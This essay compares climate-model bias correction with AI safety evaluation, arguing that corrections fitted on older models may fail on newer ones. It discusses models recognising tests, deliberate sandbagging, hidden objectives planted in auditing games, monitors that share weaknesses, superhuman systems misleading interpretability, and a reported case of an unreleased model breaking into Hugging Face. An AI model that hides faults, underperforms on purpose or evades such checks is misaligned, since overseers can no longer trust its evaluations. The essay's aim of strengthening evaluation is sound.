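An analogical argument starts from known similarities between two things and concludes that they share a further feature. Similarity alone is weak support, as an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) shows. "Has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is the same length as" among lines. Swans of one colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect lines of equal length to do so.

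Climate scientists and AI evaluators can both subtract an old error from a new reading, but this similarity is just as superficial. Even within climate science, the same subtraction works well for large-scale winds and badly for temperatures in the Alps, so the arithmetic can't be why corrections fail.

The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed stricter conditions in 1966. The known similarities must have a causal connection to the conclusion, and the two cases must not differ in an essential causal respect. For example, physicists once modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy became unacceptable by Hesse's standard, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids. Paul Bartha later proposed a more flexible version. The original case must show a clear connection between the similarities and the conclusion, and there must be reason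 to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case. A known difference rules out the analogy if it would break that connection, which depends on the argument being made.

A climate bias correction captures the size of a climate model's error but not its cause, so when warming melts the snow that produced part of the error, the correction no longer matches the error. AI evaluations can have the same problem if greater capability changes the causes of a test's error, as happens when a fixed token budget holds back stronger models more, or when a grader is weaker than the model it marks. The comparison breaks down for an error that doesn't depend on capability. If a spreadsheet fault added two points to every model's score, subtracting two points would work for any future model.

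The warning therefore needs a separate argument for each kind of error. This fits the philosopher John Norton's view that a local fact, rather than a general formula, supports each analogical inference. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) examines this view.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some analogies are meant to give a hypothesis a degree of probability, while others are meant only to show that it deserves investigation. The climate comparison can show that it's worth investigating whether AI safety evaluations fail to extrapolate to future systems, but its numbers don't apply to AI. The share of a climate correction's benefit that remains after 3 degrees of warming can't be used to estimate how much of a grader's correction will survive the next AI model.

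### Physics stays the same, but AI designs change

The atmosphere of 2085 will obey the same physical laws as today's, and a climate model normally keeps the same equations and grid throughout a simulation. AI developers, however, can change the training data, the training method, and the model's size and tools between releases. This difference strengthens the warning against extrapolating safety evaluations, because fewer causes of error are certain to stay the same.

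Climate scientists can also use perfect-model tests to check a correction in a simulated warmer world, but evaluators can't simulate a language model that hasn't been trained. They can instead test a correction on past generations of AI models, though the results are informative about the next generation only if the next design change affects the error in much the same way as earlier ones did.

Successive models are seldom completely new, though. For example, many rates of misbehaviour barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Bias can also change when the physics doesn't, as failed corrections in the Alps show. So this difference makes a correction less dependable after a major redesign, but gives little reason to distrust one after a minor update.

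### Capability has no single scale

Climate scientists can plot a correction's error against degrees of warming, as in the experiment on American temperatures. AI evaluators have no comparable unit for capability, because a model's abilities can improve separately and a combined benchmark score hides the differences. The score is also made up of test results, which may contain the errors that evaluators want to study.

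The finding that climate errors grew faster than the warming doesn't translate directly to AI, because equal increases in a combined capability score may come from different abilities. If a grader's error doubled while the score rose from 50 to 60, that wouldn't show how the error would change between 60 and 70.

This makes it harder to predict when a correction will fail, but it also gives evaluators more reason to doubt an old correction, since they can't easily tell how far a new model lies outside the calibration range. The contrast with climate is smaller than it first appears, because errors in the American experiment seemed to depend less on the amount of warming than on how often temperatures left the local calibration range. The relevant distance in AI is probably also specific to each test.

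### The climate doesn't react to being measured

AI models can behave differently when they recognise a test, as several recent models appear to do, and developers can change a model in response to its results. Measuring the weather doesn't change it in a way that makes a climate model look better. This difference strengthens the warning more than any other, because it can push errors towards making an AI model look safe.

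The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a better precedent here than anything in the climate. In 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency found that Volkswagen had programmed engines to switch on their emission controls only during laboratory tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times more nitrogen oxides. Holden Karnofsky discusses the case in *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, on his blog Cold Takes.

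Suppose a regulator had studied ordinary cars and found that they emitted 20 per cent more on the road than in the laboratory. It could then sensibly have corrected laboratory results by multiplying them by 1.2. For a Volkswagen that emitted 1 unit in the laboratory, this correction would have predicted 1.2 units on the road, when the true figure could have been around 40. More data on ordinary cars would not have helped, because those cars did not have what caused the Volkswagen's much larger gap between laboratory and road emissions.

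Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught Volkswagen's deception through independent road tests and by understanding the device that produced it. Both methods may be unavailable for the most serious AI risk. Evaluators shouldn't give a model a real opportunity to disempower people just to see what it does, and they may not understand how it works internally well enough to find an equivalent device.

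A test can also lose its value without any deception. Suppose that it finds 8 of a model's 10 faults. An evaluator who knows this could multiply the number found by 1.25 to estimate the total, and the estimate would be exactly right. The developer then fixes those 8 faults and runs the test again. It finds none, so the corrected estimate is zero, but two faults remain because the repairs removed only the faults that the test could detect.

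Climate models, unlike the climate itself, can change in response to a published result. *Emergent constraints on climate sensitivities* (Williamson, Thackeray and colleagues, 2020) warns that modellers may adjust new models, perhaps unconsciously, so that their projections fall within an accepted range. For example, a team might add nitrogen limits on plant growth, which reduce the carbon that land can store, and then exaggerate the fertilising effect of carbon dioxide to restore the expected total. The new model would appear to confirm the earlier range, but only because the team had adjusted it to match. Williamson and colleagues had not encountered this problem when they wrote, whereas training AI systems on tasks that resemble the tests is already common.

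### New AI models arrive within months

Weather forecasters improve hurricane models by comparing many forecasts with the hurricanes that follow. Climate scientists can't do this for the end of the century because, as Williamson and colleagues point out, the real climate has only one future. AI evaluators are closer to the hurricane forecasters. They can have people grade a new model's answers, give it more computing power or observe it in use, and they can soon check again on another model. This weakens the warning considerably, because a correction that fails on a new model need not mislead evaluators for long if they can measure the new error.

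Seasonal climate forecasts show the value of recent feedback. *Standard assessments of climate forecast skill can be misleading* (Risbey, Squire and colleagues, 2021) compares several ways of correcting El Niño forecasts, judging climate models against a simple statistical forecast over 1999–2016. The climate models did better when the correction used a moving window of years before each forecast, or all earlier forecasts, than when it used only 1982–1998. That fixed period became less relevant as time passed.

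However, feedback helps only if it arrives before the decision. Risbey and colleagues call a correction "unfair" if it uses observations from after a forecast begins. Many studies of past forecasts use such corrections and probably overstate the skill a live forecast could achieve. An AI evaluator would make the same mistake by fitting a correction to a model's behaviour after release and then presenting that correction as evidence that the pre-release test had worked.

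For some AI risks, such as help with a biological attack, useful feedback may not come in time. AI evaluation's advantage over climate science is therefore large for ordinary grading errors but small for some of the most serious risks.

### Weather services refit their corrections after an upgrade

A warming climate puts the same climate model in new conditions. A new AI model is more like a new version of a forecasting model, because engineers introduce it on a known date and can immediately run it on old cases. Weather services have long experience with how such changes affect statistical corrections. *Statistical Postprocessing for Weather Forecasts* reports that these corrections are now a key part of forecasting at many weather services.

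A simple correction fits a line to past forecasts and observations:

corrected forecast = α + β × raw forecast

*Correcting for model changes in statistical postprocessing* (Demaeyer and Vannitsem, 2020) studies a version in which β scales the forecasts to vary as much as the observations, and α then shifts them so that the averages agree. Suppose observed temperatures average 15°C with a standard deviation of 4°C, while an old model's forecasts average 17°C with a standard deviation of 5°C. Then β is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, and α is 15 − 0.8 × 17 = 1.4°C.

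Now suppose that an upgrade removes both faults. The new model correctly forecasts 15°C for an average day and 23°C for a hot one, but the old correction lowers these to 13.4 and 19.8°C, introducing errors of 1.6 and 3.2 degrees.

The standard remedy is to run the new model from the starting conditions of past dates, for which the weather is already known, and fit the correction again. Forecasters call these runs reforecasts. Hamill (2011), in *Addressing model uncertainty through statistical post-processing using reforecasts*, advised regenerating the whole set when the model changes, because its biases may change too. This takes a lot of computing. Demaeyer and Vannitsem report that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and the US National Weather Service each produce hundreds of reforecasts a week.

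A correction can fail even if the forecasting model stays the same. Hamill (2017), in *Changes in the Systematic Errors of Global Reforecasts*, examined an American set of forecasts that used one fixed model for every date since 1985. However, the system that estimated the starting state of the atmosphere changed several times from 2011 onwards. Over the central United States in April to June, the 80th percentile of one output, a measure of the energy available to thunderstorms, rose from 800 joules per kilogram before 2011 to about 2,100 afterwards. The main cause was probably extra moisture near the ground in the newer starting conditions.

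The effect was larger in one-day forecasts than in five-day ones, which had more time to drift toward the model's usual behavior. Rainfall forecasts showed no obvious change, so a forecaster who checked only rainfall could have concluded that the old corrections still worked, even though those that relied on thunderstorm energy no longer did. An AI developer can cause a similar problem by giving an unchanged model new tools or supporting software.

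Hamill concludes that a weather service should consider how a model upgrade would affect its bias corrections before adopting it, because an upgrade that reduces errors slightly but changes the biases a lot may make the corrected forecasts worse. The service may even prefer a model with somewhat larger errors and a low, steady bias. An AI company, by contrast, is unlikely to hold back a more capable model to keep last year's calibration valid.

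Forecasters may be able to avoid some of the reruns when the change is small. Demaeyer and Vannitsem treated an upgrade as a slight disturbance to the old model's equations and calculated how α and β should change. In a very simple random model, the calculation gave the exact answer. In a simplified atmospheric model, it worked for forecasts up to four days ahead, after which the correction itself was no longer effective. The method requires engineers to write the change as explicit terms in the equations. Nobody can do that for the effect of retraining on a language model's answers, so AI evaluators have to run the new model.

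Reforecasting has one important limit as a precedent. The weather is the same whichever model forecasts it, so weather services can check reforecasts against old observations. A new AI model gives new answers, and its abilities are new too. Old answer keys still work for exam questions, but people have to grade new open-ended answers. OpenAI's simulated deployments, in which a new model replies to old conversations, come close to reforecasts. But they have no old observations to be checked against, because nobody knows how the new model will behave in use until after its release.

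### A relation that held in one generation of models

Emergent constraints are an even closer match in one respect, because researchers have tested them on successive generations of models. An emergent constraint is a statistical relation, across many climate models, between something scientists can observe today and something they want to know about the future. In the notation of Williamson and colleagues, it has the form

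Y = f(X) + ε

where X is the observable quantity, Y is the future one and ε is a small remainder. Researchers fit f on the models, then enter the real-world value of X to estimate the real-world value of Y. Predicting an AI model's behaviour in use from its test score has the same structure. Each model supplies one pair of values, and a new model may not follow the relation among the old ones.

Some emergent constraints persist in newer models. Melting snow amplifies warming both every spring and over the long term, and models with a strong spring effect also tend to have a strong long-term effect. This relation held in three generations of climate models (CMIP3, CMIP5 and CMIP6). The two effects are the same physical process on different timescales, which is a good reason for the relation to persist.

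The record is worse for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, tested 11 published constraints. Researchers had derived most of them from CMIP5 models and none from CMIP6. The table shows five, with the share of the differences in sensitivity that each one explains and the resulting estimate for the real climate:

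| Observable quantity | Share explained, CMIP5 | Share explained, CMIP6 | Estimate in °C, CMIP5 | Estimate in °C, CMIP6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response of tropical low clouds' reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.3 ± 1.1 |
| Cloud cover in the tropics compared with southern mid-latitudes | 38% | 18% | 3.7 ± 0.6 | 4.2 ± 1.0 |
| Rainfall error over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | under 1% | 3.9 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 1.1 |
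| Year-to-year variation in global temperature | 31% | 1% | 3.0 ± 0.7 | 3.7 ± 1.1 |
| Seasonal response of low sea clouds to sea temperature | 5% | 62% | 3.4 ± 0.7 | 3.8 ± 0.7 |

(The ranges have a 66 per cent probability.)

Eight of the 11 relations were statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in CMIP5, and five were in CMIP6. Only three were significant in both generations, and even these were much weaker in CMIP6, as the first two rows show. Five significant relations are still far more than chance would produce, so the constraints still had some value.

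On average, the estimated ranges were 51 per cent wider in CMIP6 than in CMIP5, and the best estimates were 12 per cent higher. The ranges widened partly because the new models disagreed more, with sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6 degrees, compared with 2.1 to 4.7 in CMIP5. Many of the new models had high sensitivities without a matching change in the observable quantities, so a line fitted on CMIP5 would have tended to predict too little warming for them.

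Schlund and colleagues think the main cause is probably changes in how models simulate clouds. In CMIP5, models differed in sensitivity mainly because they simulated low clouds over subtropical seas differently. In CMIP6, clouds over the Southern Ocean became more important. A constraint based on subtropical clouds could therefore still describe those clouds well but become much worse at predicting sensitivity.

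Something similar could happen in AI if older models differed mainly in whether they could write working code, while nearly all newer ones could and differed instead in whether they could plan a long project. A coding test might then predict overall usefulness well among the older models but poorly among the newer ones, even if it still measured coding accurately.

Some of the relations may also have arisen by chance. The weak result for CMIP5 in the last row of the table depends on which models are included. The constraint explained 38 per cent of the variation among the CMIP5 models available from the original study, but only 5 per cent after Schlund and colleagues added 11 more. In an earlier review, Caldwell and colleagues judged only 4 of 19 constraints credible, and only 1 of the 5 they tested on a newer generation of models passed. These fits typically used a couple of dozen climate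 models. OpenAI's correction for misbehaviour rates used three AI models, so a good fit there is much weaker evidence that the relation will last.

The test has two limits. Schlund and colleagues refitted each relation on CMIP6, so their figures don't directly measure how accurately the original fits would predict the new models. Williamson and colleagues add that modelling centres reuse code, which can make a new generation an easier test than it seems, since a constraint may hold partly because the new models inherited code from the old ones. AI models from one company also share data and methods, so a correction that works on a company's next model may still fail on a competitor's.

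### Does climate add anything to the general rule?

Machine-learning researchers already know that a relation fitted on one set of data may fail on another, a problem they call distribution shift. A critic may say that this applies directly to AI evaluations, so the comparison with climate is unnecessary.

The critic is right about the logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the same point about arguments from example. If "all wars against neighbours are evil" is an independent premise, we can conclude that a particular war is evil without citing an earlier one. Similarly, we can derive the break-even rule with simple algebra, without referring to climate.

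The rule about distribution shift is only that a correction may fail. It doesn't cover which corrections will fail or whether an ordinary check would reveal the failure. Climate science has examples of both problems. Quantile mapping turned Southern Ocean temperatures into plausible European rainfall and passed cross-validation. Biases with stable causes persisted through strong warming, while others changed sharply. Evaluators can learn from these cases to look for the cause of an error and to distrust a check that a meaningless correction could pass. They could work this out from the general rule, but the examples make it easier to see.

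The cases can't supply the missing numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a stronger kind of analogy, in which a known set of factors fully determines the answer. If a used car's price depends only on its make, age, mileage, condition and a few similar factors, two cars that match on all of them have the same price. Nobody has a comparable list of factors that determine whether a correction keeps working, and climate and AI would not match on all of them if someone did.

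Benjamin Franklin's reasoning about lightning is a better model. In 1749, he listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, suggested that pointed metal would attract lightning too, and concluded, "Let the experiment be made." Once someone has made the experiment, its result matters more than the list. AI researchers have now run several of the relevant experiments, and their results carry more weight than the climate evidence. The comparison is still a reason to look for errors that nobody has yet measured across generations, such as the effect of fine-tuning on test scores.

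### Does anything carry over to far more capable systems?

The opposite objection is that the comparison is too reassuring. A climate correction often keeps much of its value, but evidence from today's AI may not carry over at all to systems far more capable than people. Karnofsky calls this the "first contact" problem, because preparing for such systems could be like preparing to meet extraterrestrials. They might coordinate so well that researchers could not use one to supervise another, or alter their own internal workings to mislead anyone trying to read those workings. They might also reason with concepts that people could not grasp even after centuries. Safety methods that worked on human-level systems could then fail without visible signs.

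Williamson and colleagues raise a similar doubt about climate. If the Earth passes a tipping point, such as the collapse of a major ocean current, it may respond to further warming completely differently. Observations from before the change might then be of little use for predicting what follows, and climate models disagree about whether and when such changes would occur.

The objection is strong against applying today's corrections to vastly superhuman systems, but much weaker against applying them to the next model. Short-range forecasts of test scores and misbehaviour rates have been fairly accurate, which could not happen if nothing carried over from one model to the next. But success over several small steps doesn't prove that a large one is safe, and nobody knows whether the path to vastly superhuman systems consists of small steps.

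Karnofsky separates this from what he calls the "lab mice" problem, which is that today's systems may lack the abilities researchers most want to study, such as skilled deception. He expects that problem to be temporary, because researchers can study more capable systems directly once they exist. But he worries that companies may by then be copying and deploying those systems so quickly that researchers have little time to learn from them.

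He doesn't claim that the "first contact" problem is certain to arise, and says he has little sympathy for high confidence either way. That caution is reasonable, because the evidence that corrections fail on stronger models also comes from today's systems. If no evidence from today's systems applied to superhuman ones, pessimistic predictions would lose their support too. Evaluators would have no estimate of the danger, so they could not conclude that their tests understated it, or by how much. A developer also could not use a reassuring test result from a weaker model as evidence that a superhuman system was safe.

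## What would evaluators do differently if they took the warning?

Evaluators would treat every correction as a forecast and record how accurate it was. They would test their methods on models with deliberately planted faults, check each correction on models newer than the ones used to fit it, and measure the error again whenever a model changed. For each safety decision, they would set a date and a capability level after which someone must renew the evidence. Developers already do parts of this, but it takes time, money and human labour, and it works better for small increases in capability than for large ones.

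### Models with planted faults

Perfect-model tests work in climate science because researchers know the answer they have hidden from the method. AI researchers can create the same situation by training a secret into a model:

1. One team gives a model a hidden aim, a bad habit or a concealed ability.
2. A second team examines the model without knowing the secret, ideally alongside ordinary models.
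3. The first team counts the secrets found, the secrets missed and the false alarms.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran such a game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model about errors in reward models, the automated systems that score answers during training, and trained it to exploit some of those errors. Four teams investigated the trained model. The three that had its weights and training data all found the hidden aim, while the fourth, which could only send it requests, did not. Four attempts are too few to give a reliable detection rate, since three successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 19% to 99%.

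*AuditBench* (Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) is a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours that it does not disclose when asked. Some investigative tools that did well when tested on their own did not help an automated investigator that used them, so even a tool's score may not hold in another set-up.

Researchers can test elicitation in the same way. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform badly unless the request contained a password. Further training on a few good examples was often enough to recover the full ability without the password. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) made the task harder in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A red team prepared five models, some of which deliberately underperformed, and a blue team could not reliably tell which ones did.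 Training on a single correct example restored the full performance of the underperforming models, but it sometimes improved the others too. An evaluator could therefore use this training to measure a model's ability, but not to prove that the model had been deliberately underperforming.

Evaluators can use a method's detection rate to work out how much a clean result should reassure them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model has a certain fault, and a method finds 80% of such faults without ever raising a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance falls to 2.2%. If the method finds only 30% of such faults in the new model, a clean result lowers the chance only to 7.2%. An evaluator who measures the 80% on planted faults and applies it to the new model is making the stationarity assumption again, because they assume the detection rate stays the same.

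Researchers do not yet know how closely planted faults resemble natural ones. In *AuditBench*, investigators had more success with behaviours planted through invented documents than with those planted through demonstrations, so the detection rate depends partly on the planting method. A natural fault might be harder to find because it developed together with the model's other abilities over a long training run. It might also be easier to find if nothing in training rewarded the model for hiding it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the company's August assessment of catastrophic risk from its models, uses evidence from planted faults with some caution. Anthropic concludes that severe hidden misalignment in the models it covers is "somewhat unlikely" based on its experience with deliberately bad training processes, and "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models.

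As in climate science, failing the test is more informative than passing it. A method that misses planted faults deserves little trust on natural ones, but finding the planted ones is only a minimum requirement. Each planted fault also needs its own training run, so testing on the largest models is expensive. Tests on smaller models don't show whether detection gets harder as models become more capable. Researchers could check this by planting the same fault in several generations of models and comparing the detection rates.

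### Holding out the newest models

Ordinary cross-validation sets aside models at random, so a correction for a 2024 model may draw on data from 2025. Validation by generation keeps to the order in which models appeared:

1. Fit the correction on the oldest generation.
2. Keep it fixed, along with the test, grader and token budget, and apply it to every later generation.
3. Record the error with and without the correction, and how far ahead each model was.
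4. Repeat from the next generation.

Suppose a test understates the ability of five successive models by 4, 5, 8, 13 and 20 points. If evaluators correct each model with the error measured on an earlier one, the average errors are as follows:

| Generations ahead | Comparisons | Error without correction | Error with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 11.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 13.7 | 8 |
| 3 | 2 | 16.5 | 12 |
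| 4 | 1 | 20 | 16 |

The correction still helps four generations ahead, but its error there is four times as large as it is one generation ahead. A developer who relied on the one-generation accuracy when planning several years ahead would badly underestimate the error. Evaluators should also plot every comparison separately, because an average can hide a trend. The four errors at a distance of one generation are 1, 3, 5 and 7 points, so the latest is nearly twice the average.

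The table also shows the method's main weakness. Five generations provide only one comparison at the greatest distance, where the evidence matters most, and the ten comparisons aren't independent because they reuse the same five models. Evaluators must also choose how to measure distance, since capability has no single scale. Generations are easy to count, but some advance capability more than others, and measuring in months misses changes in the speed of progress.

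The procedure takes little work if evaluators have kept the old models, or at least their answers. Existing backtests of capability forecasts work this way over short periods. Evaluators could add the plot of error against distance to these backtests by predicting two or three groups of models ahead instead of one.

### Corrections that change with capability

If the plot shows a steady drift, evaluators can build it into the correction, for example with a straight line:

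b(c) = p + q × c

Here c is the model's test score, b is the bias at that score, and p and q are constants fitted on older models. This assumption is better than a constant bias when the bias changes steadily, but fitting it takes more data than evaluators usually have.

Suppose three models scored 30, 40 and 50% on a test, and careful work showed that the test understated their abilities by 6, 9 and 15 points. A new model scores 70%.

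| Form of the correction | Predicted bias | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| Constant average | −10 | 80% |
| Straight line | −23.5 | 93.5% |
| Curve through all three points | −36 | 106% |

The curve fits the old models perfectly but gives an impossible prediction for the new one. The line passes within one point of every old model, but it is fitted to only one more data point than a line requires, so the standard 95% interval for its prediction is about 38 points either way. With ten models spread evenly over the same range and with the same scatter, the interval would shrink to about 5 points either way if the trend stayed linear beyond 50%. Evaluators can add data points by testing smaller versions of a model or versions saved during its training, but these share the model's data and design, so they provide less evidence about a different model.

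Climate scientists have more to learn from because they can simulate many futures. *Transferring climate change physical knowledge* (Immorlano, Eyring and colleagues, 2025) trained 66 neural networks on the output of 22 climate models under three emission scenarios, one network for each combination. Each network learned how temperatures around the world respond to greenhouse gases, including in the simulated future. The researchers then continued the training on real temperatures from 1979 to 2022. These observations adjusted the response the networks had already learned, instead of supplying one fixed bias.

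Immorlano and colleagues checked the method by leaving out each climate model in turn and treating it as reality. They adjusted the other networks to its simulated past and compared their projections with its simulated future. In the middle scenario, the average error for 2081–2098 was 0.28°C. When adjusted to real observations, the networks projected 2.61°C of warming by 2098 compared with 1850–1900, with a range of 2.36 to 3.03. The plain average of the climate models was 2.98°C, with a range of 2.28 to 4.13.

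The narrower range is impressive but may understate the uncertainty. In the check, the networks could learn from a simulated past starting in 1850, but the real record used in the study starts in 1979. An error shared by all 22 climate models would also affect both the training and the check.

AI evaluators could borrow the idea by pooling model families from several developers. If the gap caused by a small token budget had grown by about half per generation in most families, an evaluator who measured a 10-point gap in a new family would expect a gap of about 15 points in its next model. But the pool would contain only past generations, and developers copy one another's methods, so a change that spread through the industry could make the correction fail for every family at once.

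### Measuring again and reporting both numbers

Any such prediction is provisional until evaluators measure the new model, which they can do by having people mark a sample of its answers. OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model shows how new measurements can change a decision. In August 2026, the company thought that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own rules. After more evaluations, it concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had. At that level, a model with suitable tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

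Relying on an old impression of a model's ability can do damage before anyone measures again. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that during testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company had underestimated what the model could do.

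When evaluators correct a result, they should publish the raw figure beside it. ErnestScribbler did this when recalculating METR's time horizons. METR uses only successful human attempts to estimate how long a task takes, and counting the failed attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%. A 10-hour horizon would become 12.8 to 14.7 hours. If the threshold were 12 hours, a reader who saw both figures would know that the model passes it only after correction, and could ask whether the correction is sound.

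A full entry might give a score of 60% and a corrected score of 75%, and state that the correction was fitted on a model two generations older and that the typical error at that distance is 8 points. The typical error comes from validation by generation, and omitting it would make the corrected score look more precise than it is.

Refitting works only if evaluators have a trusted measurement to fit to. Once people can no longer judge a model's work reliably, refitting a faulty grader to their judgements would only make it agree with another faulty measurement.

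### Checks with different weaknesses

Using several methods can protect evaluators from a faulty correction if the methods fail for different reasons. Suppose four methods each miss a dangerous trait 20% of the time. If their failures are independent, all four miss it only 0.16% of the time. If they all fail for the same reason, such as the model recognising every test, all four miss it 20% of the time, as often as one method alone.

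OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches that the company combines: fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and adversarial auditing, in which investigators search for faults. A model that behaves well only on recognisable tests could pass the fixed ones and still be caught by monitoring during use. But if the same automated grader marked the output of all three approaches, they could all miss the same faults.

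Anthropic's argument against severe hidden misalignment also has four parts: its experience with earlier models, its experience with deliberately bad training, a review of how it trained the current models, and tests of their alignment. It judges the misalignment "very unlikely" overall, a stronger verdict than it draws from any one part. The stronger verdict is reasonable only to the extent that the parts have different weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that capabilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale, which would weaken the evidence from both earlier models and deliberately bad training. It also acknowledges that models might recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken the evidence from the current tests and probably also the conclusions about earlier models that rested on similar tests.

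METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research and development, but it relied on different evidence. Part of Anthropic's argument rested on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". On that evidence alone, METR would probably have rejected the conclusion. It accepted the conclusion because of two other sources that did not share the survey's faults. METR's own later evaluations indicated that the model could not do such work in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had.

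Outside evaluators can add this kind of independence. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. All four are less likely to have a commercial interest in a good result than any one of them is, but they could still make the same error if they ran similar tests on a model that recognised the tests.

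### When evidence should expire

Some safety assessments already limit the models they cover. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk of harmful autonomous action by the company's deployed models was very low as of summer 2025. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that Anthropic also applied this conclusion to future models within a stated scope. Anthropic's August 2026 report covers models up to 15 July 2026.

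METR's review of the August report shows why a date is not enough. Anthropic had rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They thought Anthropic's evidence was far from enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report, so METR's later, deeper assessments may carry more weight.

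The argument that a model is safe because its abilities are limited can be sound for today's models, but it weakens with every gain in capability. A stronger model might still behave well, but by definition it can do more. If evaluators judge a model safe only because it can't complete a long attack without help, that assessment should expire when a model can.

That point may arrive before anyone notices. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the danger of AI systems speeding up AI research, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic's report also lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons. An update can improve a threshold, but a capability limit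 works as an expiry condition only if the developer commits to it before a model reaches it.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* uses capability levels in a similar way. A model that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. A safety argument that relies on a model being below "Critical" therefore no longer holds once the model reaches that level, as Astra did. Constantin reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework because most of the text dates from December 2023 and no longer fits its systems.

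Other commitments tie reviews to dates or changes to the model. According to *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, the company will consider at least every six months whether to update the safety reports on its most capable models. It must revise a report if further training changes a model's abilities or a new integration raises the risk. This rule covers a common gap, since a model can change while its product name stays the same.

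METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company a much more promising way to assess misalignment than assessments of single models at public release, partly because companies use models internally before releasing them. But even periodic assessments can go out of date if they are too far apart. At the pace METR estimated for models since 2024, the time horizon of the best models grows about fourfold in six months.

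Evaluators could therefore set a conclusion to expire at a date or a capability limit, whichever comes first. For example, an assessment might apply until 31 March to models with an 80% time horizon below 8 hours on a budget of 50 million tokens, and lapse earlier if the developer trains a model on tasks like those in the test. The condition should include the token budget because the same model can have a much shorter time horizon on a small budget.

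OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research in isolated computer systems to use by staff, and another before its release to the public, according to *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November 2026. These stages let evaluators test their predictions at moderate risk. They could use the research tests to predict how often a model will overstep its instructions when staff use it, then compare that prediction with the monitoring records before predicting the model's behaviour in public use.

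Staged reviews do not help with an ability that becomes dangerous during training, so a developer also needs checks within the research stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any reinforcement learning run on its most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument of the kind used in aviation. OpenAI treats that as a distant goal because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complications. This is a form of the stationarity problem, since a safety case for one level may leave out what matters at the next.

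### Delay, cost and lost evidence

All of this slows developers down. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring, which checks every token and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes, adds about 20% to the computing power used. The company also paused reinforcement learning for about two weeks. Those steps were for monitoring and securing models, and repeated human marking, elicitation and planted-fault tests would add more work.

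A company that accepts such burdens alone may fall behind its rivals. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes OpenAI's proposal for common rules that would require every developer to show adequate safeguards at each new capability threshold, though OpenAI has not settled the first threshold or how to pass it. Existing policies already show the competitive pressure. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays an objection from Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that the company's current safety policy drops its promise to slow down or stop unilaterally if it can't give enough assurance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary flexibility. Flexibility has some value when methods are this immature, but setting an expiry date on safety evidence protects nobody if nothing happens when the evidence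 expires.

Delay can also keep a more dangerous model in use. In AISI's simulated exercises, Mythos 5 attacked far more often than its successor, Mythos 5.1. If even part of that improvement was real, holding back Mythos 5.1 for months of recalibration would have left users with Mythos 5. A developer could avoid this by restricting the old model during the wait, at a further commercial cost.

A deeper objection is that nobody knows enough to set an expiry date for a safety assessment. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful systems might try to escape human control, and that it's hard to bound the risk confidently even over a few months. Training may simply have taught models to do well on the alignment tests. On this view, an exact date or capability limit could suggest false precision. That is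 a good reason to choose short periods and publish the reasoning behind them, but not to omit a limit, because an assessment without one implies that its findings hold indefinitely.

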